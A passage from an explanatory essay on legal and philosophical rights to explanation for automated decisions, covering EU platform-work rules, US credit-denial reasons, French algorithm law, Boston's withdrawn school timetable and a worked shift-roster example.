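New legislation removes the restriction for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) covers systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, expressly including decisions about their access to work assignments, the organization of those assignments and their working time. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. The directive applies if A is a courier who gets shifts through a delivery app, but not if A works in an ordinary shop, even if a computer generates the shop's roster.

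The directive requires two kinds of explanation. The first, in Article 9, requires the platform to tell workers the main parameters its system uses and their relative importance, including how a worker's personal data or behaviour influence the decisions. The platform must do this by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Of all the requirements in these laws, this one comes closest to the unifying view, because one statement of the rule covers every shift and every courier.

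It can also reveal things that "this roster was cheapest" would hide. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) mentions a 2020 Bologna ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A program could count such a penalty as a cost, and it would still be true that the roster it chose had the lowest total.

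Article 11 concerns individual decisions and is much closer to the pragmatic view. A can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that the system took or supported. The platform must also provide a contact person with whom A can discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons" behind it. A could therefore ask "Why not shift 1?", hear the answer, and then ask "Why not shift 3?" If A requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. For more serious decisions, such as closing a worker's account, a human must make the decision, and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect.

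Workers' representatives get more detailed information than individual workers, and can bring in an expert when the platform consults them about introducing or substantially changing such a system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. An expert who could rerun the program with different cost settings would learn far more about it than a courier could from a list of parameters.

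In most of the EU, A can't yet use these rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. A directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that hasn't put it into national law can't normally enforce it against a private company.

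The GDPR still applies there, and its penalties can be large. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a fine that followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had told drivers too little about automated decisions. Uber has since stopped these practices and appealed. The case was about drivers losing access to the app, so it doesn't show that an authority would impose a similar fine over the allocation of rides or shifts.

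### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to report that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. That explanation is much like "it came out best", and the rule against it was in place decades before anyone applied it to machine learning.

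Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender's reasons must be factors it actually considered or scored, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. To find the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. For example, if the applicant scored 10 for income and 4 for length of residence, and applicants who only just passed averaged 12 and 11, length of residence is the first reason to give.

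This is again closest to the causal view, though the method also involves a contrast because it compares the applicant with people who got the loan. But the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or how much longer it would have to be. CK could expect more under the EU ruling.

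The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued two circulars on complex models. In 2022, it said that a lender can't use its model's opacity as an excuse for failing to identify the reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from its sample list of reasons if that item doesn't reflect the real one. The bureau can easily revoke such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complicated models.

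Neither applies to work rosters, but a roster notice in the American style could leave out what a worker needs to know. The employer might tell A that the principal reason was "your cost on shift 1". The program did use that cost, but A might still respond by taking the course that changed nothing. A lender would face a similar problem if it had a fixed sum to lend and searched for the most profitable combination of loans. It might reject an applicant only because two smaller loans fit the budget better, and a list of the applicant's own shortcomings would not include this reason.

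Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and other matters as well as loans. As enacted, it requires an organization that makes an adverse decision using a high-risk AI system to disclose the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and the kinds and sources of data it used. The person can then correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if that is technically feasible. This law, too, is closest to the causal view. Legislators began trying to rewrite it almost immediately, and in 2025 they postponed it before it took effect, so anyone relying on it would first have to check which version was in force on the day of the decision. Even the original text would probably not help A, because it covers decisions that significantly affect whether someone gets a job or an employment opportunity, and a change of shift seldom would.

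### Algorithms that revise their own rules

French law governs which algorithms a public authority may use, as well as what it must say about them. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council upheld a law that allows authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It did so on the understanding that the authority stays in control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied in their case. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's supervision and approval. It also can't base a decision solely on an algorithm whose principles of operation it would have to keep secret.

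The second condition is stricter than the procedure for trade secrets in CK's case. An EU court can weigh a company's secret against a person's right to know, but a French authority whose algorithm is secret has to stop basing decisions on that algorithm alone.

The Council's reasoning also fits the causal view, because it requires the authority to know how the algorithm treated the particular person. Of these rules, it is the furthest from the fourth view, because a record of good decisions doesn't help an authority that can't explain how the algorithm made them.

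An exhaustive search passes the French test fairly easily. Its rules stay the same from one decision to the next, however many options it examines, and an official can state them in a few sentences. If a French authority used such a program to assign civil servants to posts, it would still have to explain each person's result intelligibly, so the complete trace would be no more use there than in Luxembourg. If the program included a neural network that revised its own cost estimates after every round without anyone approving the changes, the authority could no longer base its decisions on the system alone, even if the search was flawless and every assignment came with a certificate.

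## What a person affected by a search should be told

An organization can comply with explanation laws and still leave people confused. In December 2017, thousands of Boston parents objected to a timetable that a computer program had produced for the city's schools. Officials told them what the timetable would achieve and how many alternatives there were. The city withdrew the timetable 16 days after approving it.

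### Boston's new school day

Boston Public Schools wanted teenagers to start school later so they could sleep longer, and wanted young children to get home before dark. This was difficult because one bus often serves several schools in turn, so changing one school's start time can affect the others. Three MIT researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, had won a competition to plan the bus routes, and they extended their program to cover start times.

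Their plan changed the start time at 84% of schools, according to the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most desirable slot. Under the old timetable, that slot was the most common only among white students, 39% of whom had it. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the share of students in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27% to more than 94%. The new start times would also have saved up to $15 million.

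John Hanlon, the district's head of operations, said there were "1.8 octodecillion" possible arrangements, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). That is 1.8 × 10^57, or about 3^120, so it is presumably the number of ways to give each of 120 schools one of three start times. The Boston Globe's figure was 10^120, which would fit ten possible start times. The program ran for about thirty minutes, so even at a trillion timetables a second it could have checked only 1.8 × 10^15, and it must have skipped nearly all the possible timetables. Neither figure shows whether a valid argument ruled out the ones it skipped. The number of alternatives also can't explain why the program picked this timetable, because the number would have been the same whichever one it picked.

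The Henderson School, which takes children from kindergarten to grade 12, was to open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. It teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children. One of them, three-year-old Lucy Karp, has a feeding tube and travels with a nurse, and her family needs almost two hours to get her out of the house. "I really don't get the logic," her father told WBUR. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, cited research that older students do better with later starts and younger ones with earlier starts. But the Henderson has both older and younger students, so the research didn't settle which way its start time should move. The district had also promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. It offered families after-school programs, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the scheduling program for a single school.

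Some parents were pleased with the plan. Others faced a school day that ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and thousands of dollars in extra childcare. The plan's designers had tried to make start times fairer, but the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, also opposed the plan. The branch argued that poorer families have less flexible lives and would find the changes hardest to manage.

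Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) records that the School Committee had approved the policy on 6 December. Chang withdrew it on 22 December, and wrote in a letter quoted in Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018* that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". In other words, the program had found a timetable that was good according to its objective, but the objective gave too little weight to disruption.

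### What the designers and critics concluded

Joi Ito, who then directed MIT's Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article blaming Boston's political process for the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes having second thoughts after meeting the designers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although white families make up only about 15% of the school population. Ito came to believe parents would have accepted the plan if they had known what the program was optimizing: teenagers' sleep, young children's journeys home, support for special needs, lower costs and equity.

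Goodman is less sure, and thinks too many families might have found the plan unacceptable however well anyone explained it. She regrets that the competition didn't ask for a "due process tool", which would let people see how a change for one person or neighbourhood would affect everyone else.

Ito's list of five aims would have helped, but probably not enough. It doesn't show how the program traded one aim against another, and a Henderson parent could support all five without learning why the school had to open at 7:15. The NAACP knew that equity was one of the aims and still objected.

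Delarue and Martin worked differently when they helped San Francisco change its school hours in 2021, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. With Zhen Lian, they used a simpler model of the buses, which cut each run from thirty minutes to tens of seconds. They gave officials a spreadsheet in which they could tick the constraints they cared about and see the best timetables that met them. The researchers aimed for several "good enough" options instead of a single best one. The timetable officials chose saved nearly $5.5 million a year, and most of the elementary school parents and staff who answered a survey a year later approved of it.

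San Francisco's experience is weaker evidence for the spreadsheet than it may seem. The city had to comply with a new state law, and its schools were teaching online when officials planned the change, so families had less of a routine to disrupt. The spreadsheet was also meant for officials rather than parents.

Boston could have given parents a much better answer with the program it had. If there were 120 schools, running the program once for each, with that school's old start time fixed, would have taken about 60 hours. The district could then have told each school's parents how much it would cost to keep their old hours and which other schools would have to change theirs.

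### What people need explanations for

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to act on their own behalf. Most people can't avoid institutions that have a great deal of power over them, such as schools, courts and employers, so they need to be able to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls this *informed self-advocacy*. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can't do any of this because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. Schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. were in a similar position when the city used a secret formula to help decide which of them to dismiss, and they could find no one to explain it.

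Vredenburgh asks organizations to state the rule they applied, give the reasons for it, and tell people what generally leads to a better result, but not to reconstruct each decision. She also says they should provide experts free of charge, because few people have the time or knowledge to use explanations on their own. One of her examples is an Australian program that demanded welfare repayments. It assumed that people earned the same amount throughout the year, so it sent false demands to people with irregular work. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct the mistakes without further explanation of their own case.

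But the Australian program assessed each person separately, whereas people on a roster compete for shifts. Workers who cost less on a shift may generally be more likely to get it, but a worker who relied on this rule would take the course that did nothing for A. A therefore needs something more specific, which one of Vredenburgh's free experts could perhaps supply.

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, holds that a satisfactory explanation identifies factors that made a difference to the decision, in a way that suits the person's purpose, such as judging whether the decision was fair or working out how to get a different one. She thinks such explanations are often difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, which weakens the case for a right to them. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

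The difficulty is much smaller for a search program, because someone can change a penalty and run it again. Studying outcomes can still reveal faults that no individual explanation would. Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm "Diminished Integration" at Boston Schools, a Report Found* describes a study of a different program, which assigned Boston children to schools. The program shortened their average journey but didn't give children in different neighbourhoods equal access to good schools. Someone still has to decide which outcomes to measure. The 2017 timetable did very well on the racial balance of start times, but the NAACP was concerned about how hard it would be for poorer families to adjust.

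In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people usually have no such right, because explanations tend to be unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a poor way to get what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right.

A critic of this kind might say that A needs fair rules and a good appeals process, and that an official who hears the appeal can find any mistake without A understanding the program. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation is of little use without a way to appeal, but she replies that an appeals process does little for people who don't know whether they have grounds to use it. She describes Kyle Behm, who failed to get a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red"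 on one, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same score would not have known that anything was wrong.

Appeals can also favour people who are already well off. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes this point about the formula that set British school-leavers' grades during the pandemic. If the formula favoured wealthy schools, as critics alleged, individual appeals would probably have raised more grades for wealthy students without lowering the ones that were already too high. A right to ask for explanations could have the same effect. In Boston, the MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the main protest came from wealthier areas. This is a good argument for Vredenburgh's free experts, and for publishing some information to everyone, whether or not they ask.

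The critics' most convincing point is that some decisions don't need an explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught by a red-light camera. A short description of what happened is enough. Vredenburgh also excludes low-stakes decisions. One inconvenient shift might count as low-stakes, but a year of shifts that clash with looking after a child would not.

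### Whether machines face a higher standard

If the manager had drawn up the roster by hand, A might have accepted "I thought it would work best". In 2019, John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people who demand transparency from algorithms often apply a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too.

Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but they said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position had any effect. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed some of them the other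 photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that we often judge human decisions adequately from explanations that mention only beliefs and desires. For example, we might be told that a judge believed an offender was sorry and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli thinks similar explanations will often be enough for machines, provided they track what the machine does. "The program wanted the lowest total cost" tracks an exhaustive search perfectly. It would help A judge whether that goal was reasonable, but it applies equally to every worker's shift.

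Karlan and Kugelberg agree that people single out automated decisions without good reason. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because algorithms take less effort to explain. Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further and hold that machines should be more transparent than people.

Boston's old timetable gave white students an advantage, and the district had not changed it for decades. Parents demanded reasons for the new timetable that few of them had ever demanded for the old one. This was something of a double standard, but it seems a reason to require an explanation for both timetables.

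A higher standard is reasonable for an exhaustive search because it is easy to meet. The program can be rerun in a moment with B's cost changed, whereas a manager can't reliably report what they would have decided last Tuesday if B had been cheaper. But people can answer further questions. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that said "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but a state senator complained that they now had no one to call. An organization that replaces a person with a program should therefore keep someone who can answer questions about it.

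### Five possible answers

An organization could tell people affected by a search any of five things. The table covers only exhaustive searches that the organization reports honestly.

| Answer | True to the process? | Can the person understand it? | Does it help them contest or change the outcome? | Does it expose a bad objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full trace | Yes, completely | Only if the problem is tiny | Rarely | Only to an expert |
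| The objective and constraints, and who chose them | Yes | Usually | They can contest the rule, but may not see how it affected them | Yes |
| A counterfactual | Yes, if someone has rerun the program to test it | Yes | Yes, if the change is within reach | Sometimes |
| An answer to "why not that?" | Yes, if someone has run the alternative | Yes | Yes, because it puts a price on the alternative | Partly |
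| An independently checked certificate | It proves the result, not how the program found it | The conclusion, but seldom the proof | Only if the check fails | No |

A bus plan in Jefferson County, Kentucky, illustrates the last column. According to *AI bus route fail* (2023), a company used AI to cut the number of school bus routes from 730 to 600. The result was reportedly a "transportation disaster". A certificate that no plan could use fewer than 600 routes would not have helped a child waiting for a bus. But anyone who knew the aim was fewer routes could have predicted that many of them would get longer.

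Stating only the objective may not be enough, however. Selbst and Barocas (2018) warn in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people can understand how a model works and still be unable to tell whether the basis for its decisions is defensible. The organization should therefore say why it chose that objective, as Vredenburgh's account also requires, and who chose it, so that people know whom to challenge.

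Counterfactuals are most useful when the person can make the change described. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) defends them as genuine explanations, but points out that being told to double a deposit is "cold comfort" for most people who want a mortgage. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* objects that explanations constructed after a decision are too unreliable to identify or overturn unfair decisions. This objection is serious when the explanation comes from a simplified copy of a complex model, but it doesn't apply to the roster, because the manager can test a counterfactual on the actual program.

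Answering "Why not that?" can indirectly reveal a bad objective. If Boston had told Henderson parents that keeping the 8:30 start would require four more buses, the parents would have noticed that the answer included buses but not nurses. They could also have argued that four buses were worth the money, which is hard to do when the only figure available is 1.8 octodecillion.

### What to tell A

The full trace for A is the list of six totals. A can check it in a minute and confirm that 15 is the lowest, but can't learn from it what to do next.

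Telling A the objective is more useful. The manager could say, "I told the program to minimize the total cost to the company, with one worker on each shift. It doesn't count what a shift costs you." A can see that this leaves out the cost of childcare during shift 2. If the manager agrees to count it, A gets shift 1. None of the other four answers would point A to that argument as directly.

The counterfactual about A's own cost on shift 1 requires a cost below 1, which may be impossible, but A would at least have learned from it that the course wouldn't work. If A were told the counterfactual about B's cost on shift 2, A could suggest that the company train B, which might well be easier.

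The clearest explanation for A, who was assigned shift 2, answers the question "Why not shift 1?" by saying that swapping with B would lower A's penalty by 2 but raise B's by 5. But B's penalty may be higher on shift 2 for medical reasons, and leaving out B's name doesn't keep the 5 private. If A is told that the total would rise by 3, A can add the 2 to get B's 5.

Most of the other answers have the same problem. A can get the 5 from the six totals, or from the counterfactual about A's own costs by subtracting 1 from A's cost of 6 on shift 2. A certificate is no better if A wants to check it personally, because A would have to compare the prices with every worker's costs. Of the five answers, only the objective and constraints reveal nothing about B.

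Probably the best solution is to let someone A trusts, such as a union representative, see the costs in confidence. The representative could check the certificate, confirm that the company was entitled to count whatever the deciding cost is based on, and tell A that this cost wasn't one of A's own. A could also ask about a specific plan: "If I take the course and my cost on shift 1 drops to 2, will I get the shift?" The representative would say no, and A would learn only that moving the others would cost at least 4. A could still work out the exact figure by asking about one imaginary cost after another, so the representative should answer only questions about changes A could really make.

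With only three workers, this can't protect B completely, because A knows who has shift 1. If B's reasons are sensitive, B's privacy should probably come before giving A a full answer about one shift. A would still know what the objective was, that an independent person had checked the result, and that taking the course would be a waste of time.

### Where the four views set the minimum

A unificationist would start with the objective and constraints, because that one rule accounts for every worker's shift, and would add any general principle about the costs. Someone who holds the causal view would want at least one tested counterfactual, since A can't tell from the rule alone which costs made the difference. On the pragmatic view, the minimum is an answer to whatever A asked. This suits A, who has a definite question, but it would have done little for Kyle Behm if he hadn't known there was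 anything to ask. Someone who thinks a checked result needs no explanation would consider an independently checked certificate enough.

None of the four would insist on the full trace. To the unificationist, it is a list of separate facts, and to the causal theorist, it mixes relevant steps with irrelevant ones. It also seldom answers the question A asked, and a certificate establishes the result more briefly.

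All four need the objective and constraints. The unificationist derives the roster from them, and the causal theorist uses them to work out what a change in cost would do. "The total would rise by 3" means little until A knows what the total includes. A certificate proves that a roster is best by a particular objective, so A can't judge the certificate's value without knowing that objective.

The four views help less with whether A should also know who chose the objective, because that is more about power than explanation. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarizes an argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. A manager has much less power over A than a government does, but A still needs to know whom to ask about counting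 childcare. In Boston, a published list of constraints, with the name of the official responsible for each, would have let Henderson parents find out whether anyone had included the promise to medically fragile students in the program.
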